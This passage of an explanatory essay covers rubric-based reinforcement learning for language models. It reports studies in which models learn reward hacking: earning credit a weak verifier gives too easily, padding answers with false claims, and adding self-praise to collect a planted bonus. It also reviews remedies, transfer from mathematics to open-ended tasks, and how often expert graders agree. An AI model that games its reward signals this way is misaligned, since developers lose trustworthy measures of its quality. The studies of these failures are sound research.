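$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

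where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the numbers for the two answers. If A gets one point more than B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time. The main model then trains to raise this number, and nobody has to read its answers as it does so.

This works for any task where people can say which of two answers they like better, but it takes a lot of comparisons. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a reward model trained on 26 million pairs. Reward models also tend to pick up superficial features such as length and formatting, as *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out. A model that trains against such a reward model for long enough will learn to write long, neatly formatted answers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect, an example of Goodhart's law, in 2023. They found that quality by a more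 trusted measure rises and then falls as training continues, according to the summary in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

An AI judge can replace human raters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) credits Constitutional AI, a 2022 method, with pioneering this kind of feedback, guided by a fixed set of written principles. In the simplest version, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 and the rating becomes the reward. This needs no human comparisons, but the judge has to decide afresh each time what makes an answer good, and small judges are not very good at it. Gunjal and colleagues had judges of several sizes score medical answers approved by practitioners and versions that the researchers had deliberately made worse. Judges of every size gave the approved answer the higher score more often when they had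 a list of criteria for the question, and the smallest judges improved most.

### What a rubric adds

Gunjal and colleagues then trained models with such lists. They collected about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science questions with reference answers, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini write a rubric for each question from its reference answer. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 units, but the safe course is to start with about 150. The rubric gives the most weight to applying the formula and recommending 150, and less to explaining why a partial correction is safer. It also lists failing to mention the danger of correcting too fast as a pitfall.

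The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is far smaller than the models leading companies sell. It wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini scored them, and each answer received credit based on how its score compared with the other 15, as in DeepSeek's run. The researchers compared several ways of scoring, including a plain rating from 1 to 10 and a rating by a judge that could see the reference answer.

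The tests used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. In the best rubric method, the judge read the rubric and then gave one overall rating. This method beat the plain rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. These are relative gains, so a 7% gain would take a score of 40 to about 43. Marking each criterion separately and adding up the marks with fixed weights did somewhat less well, and using the same generic criteria for every question did worse.

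The smaller gain, on GPQA-Diamond, is arguably more convincing because its questions have right answers. HealthBench scores answers against a rubric, as the training did, so the model had been prepared for that kind of test.

In a second experiment, which shows where the gain comes from, Gunjal and colleagues trained on about 3,500 of the HealthBench conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| How the model was trained | HealthBench score |
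|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, with no reward | 20.4% |
| Judge gives a plain rating | 23.9% |
| Judge sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge sees an AI-written rubric, written without the reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge sees a rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Judge sees an AI-written rubric, written from the reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer alone adds about 8 points to the plain rating. A rubric written without one also adds about 8, and a rubric written from one adds 12. So a rubric helps even without a reference answer, which is encouraging for tasks like the reorganisation plan. But about 4 of the 12 points depend on someone already knowing what a good answer looks like.

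### How a rubric becomes a number

In the version that marks criteria one by one, the reward is a weighted share of the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k > 0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k < 0} |w_k|\,(1 - g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier decides that the criterion holds and 0 otherwise. A criterion with a negative weight describes a fault, so an answer earns that weight by avoiding the fault.

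Suppose a rubric for reorganisation plans gives a weight of 5 to a rota that covers every hour, 3 to naming a manager for each team, and −2 to stating a false figure about the department. Ignoring signs, the weights add up to 10. A short plan has the rota, names no managers and says nothing false:

$$R = \frac{5 + 0 + 2}{10} = 0.7$$

A padded plan has the rota and the managers, but also a false figure:

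$$R = \frac{5 + 3 + 0}{10} = 0.8$$

Training would therefore teach the model to write padded plans. The training procedure magnifies the small difference in scores by rescaling it. If 8 of the 16 plans scored like the short one and 8 like the padded one, the mean would be 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.05, so the short plans would get a credit of −1 and the padded ones +1. With the same even split, a gap of 0.01 would produce the same credits.

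The short plan wins only if the penalty for a false figure is more than 3, because naming the managers earns 3. A penalty deters a fault only when it outweighs whatever the model gains along with the fault, and the designer has to guess this in advance for every fault that matters. (The rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on have only positive weights. They reward an answer for *not* inventing facts, which comes to the same thing.)

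### When the verifier gives credit too easily

A model can get an undeservedly high rubric score in two ways. The verifier may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet every criterion and still be poor because the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their study to distinguish between the two.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter model four times, once for each combination of subject (medicine or science) and verifier (weak or strong). A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) took no part in training but served as the reference. It marked the same answers as the verifier against the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores came from the marking. The weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong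 one, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of both but costs much more to run.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the verifier credited but had not credited 25 steps earlier. They counted a new credit as incorrect if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training run | Share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak verifier | Rose from 39% to 65% |
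| Science, weak verifier | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong verifier | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science, strong verifier | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

These shares are of *new* credits, weighted by importance, not of the whole reward. A criterion that the verifier marks inconsistently can count as new several times, so the undeserved share of the whole reward could be much lower. The rise could also be partly because the model was running out of real improvements to make.

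But the medical model's answers did get worse, even as the weak verifier's score kept rising. On HealthBench, graded by GPT-4.1, the model trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. Training with the strong verifier brought the model to 31.6%. By this measure, training with the weak verifier was still better than no training, but more than half of the steps were wasted or harmful.

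The verifiers' most common error was accepting an answer that met only part of a criterion, which accounted for about a third of some 53,000 cases. For example, one criterion requires an answer to say that plasma increases more than red cells in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood, and a verifier might accept an answer that says only one of these. Verifiers also credited claims that an answer only implied, and accepted answers because they were on the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in almost the same proportions. This suggests that part of the difficulty is in applying criteria written in ordinary language, whichever model does it.

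Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to detect the turning point without running the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then computed how likely the same model was to write those answers without seeing the rubric. If training is working, the model increasingly follows the rubric without seeing it, and the probabilities of the answers with and without the rubric move together. In the weak-verifier runs, they stopped moving together partway through training, within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

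In the same test, before any of this training, the model scored 0.75 with the panel on medical questions when it could read the rubric. After training with the weak verifier, it never scored more than 0.38 without the rubric. A company that can write good criteria for a task may therefore gain more by including them in the instructions than by training on them, at least if the criteria are what it cares about.

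### When the rubric leaves something out

A better verifier can't help with qualities that the rubric doesn't mention. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model's answers before and after training with the strong verifier. The three panel models judged each pair once with the rubric and once without it. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Excluding ties, the shares were 86% and 82%, and in 70% of those cases the judges preferred the trained model with the rubric and the untrained one without it.

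The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely explanation is that most of the criteria reward answers for including something. Criteria such as "lists at least three symptoms" carried 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics, while those for avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. During training, answers went from meeting 27.6% of the first kind to 42.5%, but the share they met of the second kind fell slightly. Answers became nearly three times as long and contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because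 they didn't train a model on rubrics with a different balance.

A rubric can list the facts an answer should include, but nobody can list every way an answer might be misleading or bloated. Training with a rubric therefore improves the qualities it covers, and in this case it made the others worse.

However, the judges without a rubric had instructions that were bound to count against the trained model. They had to rate conciseness and relevance, count false claims, and score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This standard is sensible, but a nurse who wants a checklist of everything to rule out might prefer the longer answer. So the experiment shows clearly that the better model depends on which of two reasonable standards is used, but it is weaker evidence that the trained model is worse. The strongest evidence that it is worse is the fall in factual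 correctness, since hardly anyone wants more false claims in medical advice.

There isn't much evidence that adding penalties solves this problem. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the pitfall criteria from their rubrics, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect that AI-written pitfalls are too vague to catch the errors a model makes. The score may also barely reflect any benefit from penalties, because about three-quarters of HealthBench's weight goes to things that should be present.

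### How far to trust the panel

All of this assumes that the panel's verdict is close to the truth. Mahmoud and colleagues checked the panel against medical and science experts, who had marked about 6,400 criteria as passed or failed. The panel members scored between 79 and 81 on a measure of agreement where 100 is perfect. The strong verifier scored 80, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science.

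Measured against human experts' marks, the panel was no more accurate than the strong verifier, so some of its rejections of 15–28% of the strong verifier's new credits are probably mistakes. The finding about the weak verifier is safer, because the experts also found that verifier worse, though only by a few points. The experts marked answers from older models that had not trained against any verifier, and answers from models trained to satisfy one may fool a panel in new ways. If the panel and the verifier share a blind spot, the study counts the resulting errors as improvements.

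Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this problem by deliberately adding a flaw to the reward. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with an ordinary AI judge, but added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer contained a chosen irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, particular words or a blessing. They tested four features on two kinds of task. In six of the eight cases, the model learned to produce the feature while the ordinary judge's score stalled or fell.

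Training with the ordinary judge raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the same judge plus the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Because the bonus was the only difference between the two runs, the cause is much clearer than in the study of rubrics. An AI judge still did the scoring, though, and judges can miss this sort of damage. On another benchmark, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers, a model trained on instruction-following tasks scored 10.5 with the bonus and 8.5 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge may have given higher scores for what the biased model had learned to do.

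The model began exploiting a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers. On instruction-following tasks, it began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116 and self-praise at about step 478. The pattern is based on only six cases, but it is worrying if it holds, because a bias that correlates with quality is the hardest for a developer to recognise.

It's unclear how these results carry over to larger models. In Wang and colleagues' study, a strict output format spread slowly after the model discovered it, apparently because the model could produce the format only 66% of the time even when asked to. A more capable model would probably have exploited it faster. But when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-verifier medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits rose by about the same amount as in the original run,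 although the larger models earned higher scores from the panel. Even a 32-billion-parameter model is small next to a leading commercial model. Most of these experiments also ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The tasks are also easier to judge than management work. A medical answer is about a page long, much of it can be checked against established facts, and an expert can grade it in minutes. None of the experiments tracked what happened to anyone who took the advice, so even a panel that agreed perfectly with the experts would measure only how good an answer looks to experts.

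### Making rubric rewards harder to exploit

The simplest remedy is a stronger verifier. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, a stronger verifier reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.3 points to about 1 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. But even in science, judges without a rubric preferred the trained model on only 37.6% of prompts. The remaining loss presumably comes largely from what the rubrics leave out, so an even better verifier would probably not remove it.

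Yang and colleagues keep the cheap verifier but ignore a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step, a method called rubric dropout. The verifier scores all 16 answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison stays fair. A model that opens every answer with a tidy summary to satisfy the "well-organized" criterion then earns credit for it only some of the time, while a good answer scores well on almost any selection of criteria.

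To measure the effect, they graded answers to questions from other benchmarks with both the training judge and a stronger judge that costs about 20 times as much. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for an 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then the answers consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, and every science answer reached the length limit.

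Averaged over the last third of training, dropout raised the stronger judge's score by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. It reduced the decline, but with half of the criteria dropped, the science score still fell 16 points from its peak. Peak scores were close, at 31.5% with dropout and 31.2% without it in medicine, and 69.8% and 67.5% in science. A developer who knew when to stop training would therefore gain little from dropout. DeepSeek's choice to stop after a few hundred steps looks sensible given these results, but finding the right moment takes either an expensive judge or an indirect signal like the one Mahmoud and colleagues devised.

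If two criteria are nearly identical and each has an independent 50% chance of being ignored, both are ignored only 25% of the time, so the model can usually still earn credit for the same trick. Ignoring near-duplicates together raises this to 50%, and it improved the results further. By contrast, giving extra weight to the criteria on which the 16 answers differed most did worse than no remedy (27.0% against 28.2% in medicine). Yang and colleagues think this gives the most weight to the criteria that the model is learning to exploit.

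Jia and colleagues have the judge compare each answer with another answer to the same question, picked at random, instead of giving it an absolute score. The judge first notes how the two differ and then writes criteria for that pair, following a fixed set of general principles. It scores each criterion from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better), and a program takes the weighted average.

Suppose the judge compares the padded reorganisation plan with the short one, using weights of 5, 3 and 2. The rotas are equally good (0), the padded plan is better on managers (+1), and its false figure makes it much worse on accuracy (−2):

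$$\frac{5 \times 0 + 3 \times 1 + 2 \times (-2)}{10} = -0.1$$

The padded plan now loses. If the judge scored the false figure as only slightly worse (−1), the padded plan would win by 0.1. So comparison can reflect how serious an error is, unlike a mark of met or not met, but the result still depends on the weights.

Jia and colleagues trained an in-house model with three different rewards and averaged its scores on five public benchmarks. The average was 68.4 with a conventional reward model, 69.4 with rubrics applied to one answer at a time, and 71.3 with adaptive rubrics used to compare answers. Most of the improvement over the reward model came from one benchmark, where the score rose from 43.8 to 54.4, and on another the score fell by a point. The benchmarks test the finished model, so they don't directly measure reward hacking. The researchers refined the general principles by checking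 which version best predicted human choices on about 2,000 pairs of answers, so human preferences are still the measure of success, though indirectly.

Researchers can also look for gaps in a rubric before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one AI tries to write a bad answer that gets full marks. In one example, the rubric requires the capital of France, and the AI's answer passes by naming Paris, although it places the city in Asia. A separate AI judge confirms that the answer is seriously flawed, and another AI rewrites the rubric so that the answer loses marks. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

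The researchers tested the repaired rubrics on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. The repaired rubrics gave that answer the higher score 77.1% of the time, 3.1 points more than the best competing method and 7 points more than rubrics an AI wrote in a single attempt. They had hardly any more criteria than before. The AI had to write out a concrete bad answer for the repair to help much. When it only described possible weaknesses in the rubric, accuracy was 71.7%, barely better than with no repair. This fits the argument from Christiano's side that a specific flaw is much easier to confirm than the absence of flaws.

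Rubrics repaired in this way also produced the best model in 13 of 15 comparisons, across three small models and five scores, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The advantage remained when the scoring corrected for length and style, which suggests the models weren't just writing longer answers. The researchers call this indirect evidence that the method reduces reward hacking.

This kind of repair can only be as good as the AI judge that confirms the flaws. It is far easier for a judge to confirm that an answer wrongly places Paris in Asia than to confirm that a reorganisation plan will drive out the best staff.

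## Experiments on whether skill at checkable tasks carries over

A developer without a good rubric for reorganisation plans could leave them out of training and hope that large improvements in a model's mathematics and coding also make it better at planning. If skill carries over well, the lack of a metric makes it hard to know how good an AI is but does little to stop it from improving. If skill carries over badly, the lack of a metric also holds back improvement.

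### How much each side expects to carry over

In a February 2026 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years at 90%. His "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that nobody can verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel. He was still almost sure that AI would be able to do such tasks, because he already saw substantial generalisation from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones.

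Amodei reasons by analogy with pre-training. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of literary text and did poorly on other kinds, while GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and generalised much better. He expects reinforcement learning to generalise better in the same way as developers move from mathematics competitions to code and then to many other tasks. He gave no figures for the generalisation he sees. He also sells these models, though he has access to results that outsiders don't.

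Patel objected that the emphasis on verification suggests the models don't really generalise, since people get better at both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. Amodei replied that generalisation is a matter of degree. In his pessimistic scenario, AI does all verifiable tasks and some others. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, mostly agrees with him and expects skills to work outside verifiable tasks, but less well. The disagreement is mainly about how much carries over, which researchers can try to measure.

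### Unfamiliar questions that still have right answers

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct final answers, and the other by imitating a larger model's correct worked solutions. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, over the four tests in each row.

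| Tests | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 53.8 | 49.8 |
| Science, code, planning and medicine | 30.2 | 51.0 | 45.3 |
| Conversation, instructions, common sense and invented facts | 45.7 | 53.2 | 21.1 |

(The paper prints 60.0 as the middle average for reinforcement learning, but the four scores behind it average 51.0.)

The 7.5-point gain in the last row is weaker evidence for Amodei's view than it looks, because about 60% of it comes from one test, which asks questions about a passage during a conversation. The model scored 10.0% on that test before training and 28.2% after. The first score is suspiciously low for a model of this size, so some of the gain may come from giving answers in the form the test requires. On the test of following instructions, the score rose only from 69.2% to 70.0%.

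The copy that learned by imitation lost more than half of its score in the last row. Huan and colleagues found that imitation changed the model's choice of words much more than reinforcement learning did, including on tasks unrelated to mathematics. When they asked the imitation-trained copy for a resignation email, it kept using words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" from its mathematical reasoning. Reinforcement learning starts from answers the model already writes, which probably explains why it disturbs other abilities less.

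But reinforcement learning can also lower scores in other subjects. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 40,000 mathematics problems. It gained 3.1 points on mathematics tests but lost 1.8 on a set of tests covering code, law, finance and medicine, even though it improved at code. After the same training, a different model, with 3 billion parameters, gained 6.5 points on mathematics and 1.4 on the other tests, so whether scores on the other tests rise or fall depends on the starting model.

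Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with the versions they started from. On average, the models gained 2.9 points in the subjects they had trained on and lost 3.2 in other subjects, where the changes ranged from −28 to +24. For the models trained on mathematics or code, the average change on tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking was only −0.3, which is closer to no transfer than to harm. Some of the scores are also questionable. On a medical test with yes, no or maybe answers, one model scored 3.3% before its training in finance and 1.3% after it. Guessing would score far higher, so the model was probably marked down for giving answers in the wrong format.

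Skill carries over more reliably between coding tasks. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports training Kimi K2.7 Code, a recent programming model, on 1,700 tasks. The model then improved on all six outside benchmarks, by 4.7 to 20 points. On one made up of software projects that take hours, much longer than anything in the training, it went from completing 1 of 20 tasks to completing 5. This suggests that a task's length is less of a barrier than its subject. But hidden tests can score all of this work, and an answer key can score the law and medicine questions in the other experiments, so none of these results covers work like the reorganisation plan.

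### From mathematics to open-ended answers

Two experiments come closer because they test models on requests such as writing an email or a story and use an AI judge to grade the answers.

Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, tested four models that others had trained mainly on mathematics. They conclude that such training "does not generalize well to open-ended tasks", because their own models, trained on everyday requests with a reward model, scored much higher. That comparison shows that direct training works better, but testing whether anything carried over requires comparing a model with its own starting point, which their figures allow for Qwen2.5-7B. On creative writing, the model scored 39.1 out of 100 with pre-training alone. A version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics scored 53.2, the developer's ordinary chat version scored 49.8,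 and Bhaskar and colleagues' version, trained on everyday requests, scored 65.7. On WildBench, a set of real user requests scored from −100 to 100, these four models scored −65.8, 4.9, 22.2 and 31.0 respectively. Quite a lot seems to have carried over from mathematics, though less than direct training provides. Other differences between these models could explain part of the gap.

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) removed most of those differences. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base with the same procedure on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the type of prompt and the source of the reward. The reward came from either a verifier that checked final answers or a reward model. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answer to one from a reference model.

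| Training | Mathematics test | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects, verifier | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Questions from many subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Everyday requests, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on mathematics with a verifier produced 45% of the AlpacaEval gain and 71% of the Arena-Hard gain that came from training directly on everyday requests. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the shares were 43% and 59%. Conversely, the model trained on everyday requests, without an answer key, did almost as well on the mathematics test as the model trained on mathematics.

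The table also provides a small test of Amodei's idea that broader training brings generalisation. With a verifier doing the scoring, moving from mathematics to questions from many subjects added about 5 points on AlpacaEval. Another model, which a different team trained on 46 times as many of these questions, scored only 30.3. More checkable questions of the same sort don't seem to close the gap. This is only weak evidence against Amodei, because the training he has in mind is far larger and more varied.

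It's less clear what carried over. A model that has only been pre-trained is bad at holding a conversation, and almost any reinforcement learning may teach it to address the request and stop when it has finished. When Yin and colleagues trained the model on only 1,000 everyday requests, it reached 34.8 on AlpacaEval, about the same as the models trained with verifiers. Training on mathematics may therefore have taught the model something basic that it could also learn from a little direct practice.

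Leading developers want to know whether more training on checkable tasks improves a model that can already do open-ended work fairly well. Yin and colleagues tested a similar case in one run, where they took the model trained on everyday requests and then trained it on mathematics. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2, and its Arena-Hard score stayed about the same. However, its mathematics score rose only from 79.2 to 80.4, so it had gained little new skill that could carry over. A fairer test would start with a chat model that still had a lot of mathematics to learn.

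Each of these answers is also a short reply to a single request, and the models are tiny by 2026 standards. The results make it unlikely that skill carries over completely or not at all. They are much weaker evidence on whether a leading model that learns to build large software systems also gets better at running a department.

### When attempts are too poor to grade

AI models might also be gaining skill that isn't visible yet. In 2026, a researcher at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research, argued this based on an exercise with 12 OpenAI models spanning three years of progress. Each model tried three times to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei. In the experiment, a small neural network is trained to recognise handwritten digits from only six pixels. Two players then argue over an image, one for the true digit and one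 for a false one. They take turns revealing pixels until six are visible, and the network's output decides the winner.

The researcher wrote a list of 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and counted how many each attempt met. GPT-3 got lost almost immediately. GPT-3.5 could write the digit classifier but not the rest, and GPT-4 Turbo filled the hard parts with placeholders. The o1 model was the first to build a real version of the game, in one of its three attempts. The programs by GPT-4.1 and o3 looked mostly right but contained subtle errors, such as a missing minus sign that made the two opponents cooperate. Most attempts succeeded from GPT-5 onwards, including all three by GPT-5.6. The number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5, but a pass-or-fail grade would have shown almost no progress until GPT-5.

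A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model meets each of the 14 requirements independently with the same probability.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4.4% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |

Going from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but someone who accepts only complete successes would barely notice it.

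The researcher also makes the stronger claim that the task would have looked impossible to verify in 2023. Attempts were so bad then that a check could not have separated better ones from worse ones, so reinforcement learning would have had no signal to learn from, as when all 16 of DeepSeek's answers to a question were wrong. On this view, people who call a task unverifiable today may only be describing how bad current attempts are.

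This is a good warning about tasks where a check exists but takes a lot of work. Someone has to write the 14 requirements, and partly correct programs make that effort worthwhile. But the task was well specified, even though it looked ill-defined, because the paper had fixed the goal in 2018 and an expert could have written the same list then. It is also only one task, and later models may have been trained on the paper or on code based on it.

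The argument applies much less to the other ways a metric can be missing. Even with a better reorganisation plan, a company would still have to wait until next year to see how many people resign, and it would still have to decide whether support staff should work at midnight.

Where competent judges disagree, better attempts may even make grading harder. Any manager can reject a plan that leaves the phones unanswered on Tuesdays, but managers start to disagree when two plans both cover the basics and differ in what they sacrifice. Better attempts in the reproduction exercise gave the check more to assess, whereas improving management plans removes the easy distinctions between them.

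Better attempts help when the goal takes shape during the work. The manager who asked why customers were leaving discovered what she wanted only because the analyst's first draft was good enough to reveal the setup problem. But she still has to choose a goal before anyone can score the final report.

### Measuring transfer without a metric

To measure how much skill carries over to ill-defined work, researchers need to score that work before and after training, but they have no metric for it. The experiments deal with this in two ways. Huan and Hu and their colleagues used questions with answer keys, which makes the scores fairly trustworthy but means the work is checkable rather than ill-defined. Bhaskar and Yin and their colleagues used more open-ended requests and accepted an AI judge's preference as a proxy for quality.

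That proxy could mislead in either direction. Training on mathematics might teach a model to lay out its answers in neat steps, and a judge might reward the neatness even if the advice were no better. The advice might also improve in ways that the judge's scores don't reflect. Yin and colleagues checked for some of this. Their model trained on everyday requests kept its lead on Arena-Hard after a correction for length and formatting, and also when Gemini 3.8 Flash replaced the original judge. But the new judge's AlpacaEval scores were much lower, at 21.9 instead of 61.2 for that model and 8.9 instead of 29.9 for the one trained on mathematics. They didn't have Gemini grade the untrained model, so it's unknown how much transfer from mathematics its scores would have shown.

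A more convincing experiment would use real outcomes. Researchers could train two versions of a model that differ only in how much mathematics and code they practised, assign them at random to companies that need a reorganisation plan, and see a year later which plans worked. If 50% of one version's plans worked and 60% of the other's, the researchers would need nearly 400 companies per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Developers would have replaced both versions by the time the results came in. The researchers would also have to get each company's managers, staff and customers to agree on whether its plan had worked.

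## Studies of how far expert and AI graders agree

A company that can't wait a year to see how its reorganisation plan turns out can ask an experienced manager to grade the plan now. The grade is useful as a metric only if another experienced manager would probably give the same one. Researchers have studied expert agreement on office work, medical advice and scientific papers, and in each case experts disagreed on between a fifth and a third of the verdicts.

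### Correcting for chance

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tests AI systems on professional work. Graders from the relevant occupation compare two unlabelled pieces of work, one by an AI and one by a person, and pick the better one or declare a tie. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Two experts who judged the same work agreed 71% of the time, and an automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

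Those figures look better than they are, because two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieved:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two verdicts are equally likely, $p_e$ is 0.5. The corrected values are then

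$$\frac{0.71 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.42 \qquad\qquad \frac{0.66 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.32$$

for the experts and the automated grader respectively. A kappa of 0 means that graders do no better than chance, and 1 means that they always agree. With a kappa of 0.42, experts agree as often as they would if they were unanimous on 42% of the tasks and tossed coins on the other 58%. The gap between 71% and 66% looks small, but after the correction the automated grader's agreement is only about three-quarters of the experts'.

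These values are rough. Patwardhan and colleagues give half credit when one grader declares a tie and the other picks a winner, so 71% is not the share of identical verdicts. They consider kappa less suitable for such scores. If wins, losses and ties were equally common, chance alone would produce 56% agreement, and the experts' agreement corrected for chance would be about 0.35.

Chance agreement also rises when one verdict is much more common than the other. The experts rated GPT-4o's work better than the human's only 12.5% of the time. If we ignore ties, two graders guessing with those odds would agree 78% of the time. This may partly explain why graders agreed most about the work of the weakest models.

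### The limit that disagreement sets

If the company relies on one expert's verdict, hiring a different expert would often change the result. Suppose that on every task the same share $x$ of experts prefers one of the two documents. Two experts picked at random then agree with probability

$$x^2 + (1-x)^2$$

This equals 0.71 when $x$ is about 0.82. A grader that always matched the majority view would therefore agree with a randomly chosen expert 82% of the time. If experts split more evenly on some tasks than on others, the limit is lower, between 71% and 82%.

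So no AI judge could match individual experts 95% of the time on such a test. But an AI judge could agree with experts more often than they agree with each other, by siding with the majority. The experts' 71% is therefore a natural target for an AI judge, but not necessarily the best possible score.

### Doctors and conference committees

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 physician verdicts from HealthBench, the medical test that several of the training experiments used. Each verdict was on whether an AI's answer met one criterion. Usually two physicians graded each case, and they agreed on 77.5% of cases. This is higher than the agreement in the GDPval result, but chance alone would produce 65% agreement, because the physicians decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time.

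NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice tested how far its reviewers agree. In 2014 the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) report in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that the committees disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. One committee accepted 43 papers and the other 44, with 22 in common. The conference repeated the experiment in 2021, when it received more than five times as many submissions. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) found in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, and that one committee would have rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted.

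| Graders | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Corrected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval experts | 71% | 50% (assumed) | 0.42 |
| GDPval automated grader and experts | 66% | 50% (assumed) | 0.32 |
| HealthBench physicians | 78% | 65% | 0.36 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2014 | 74% | 63% | 0.31 |
| NeurIPS committees, 2021 | 77% | 65% | 0.34 |

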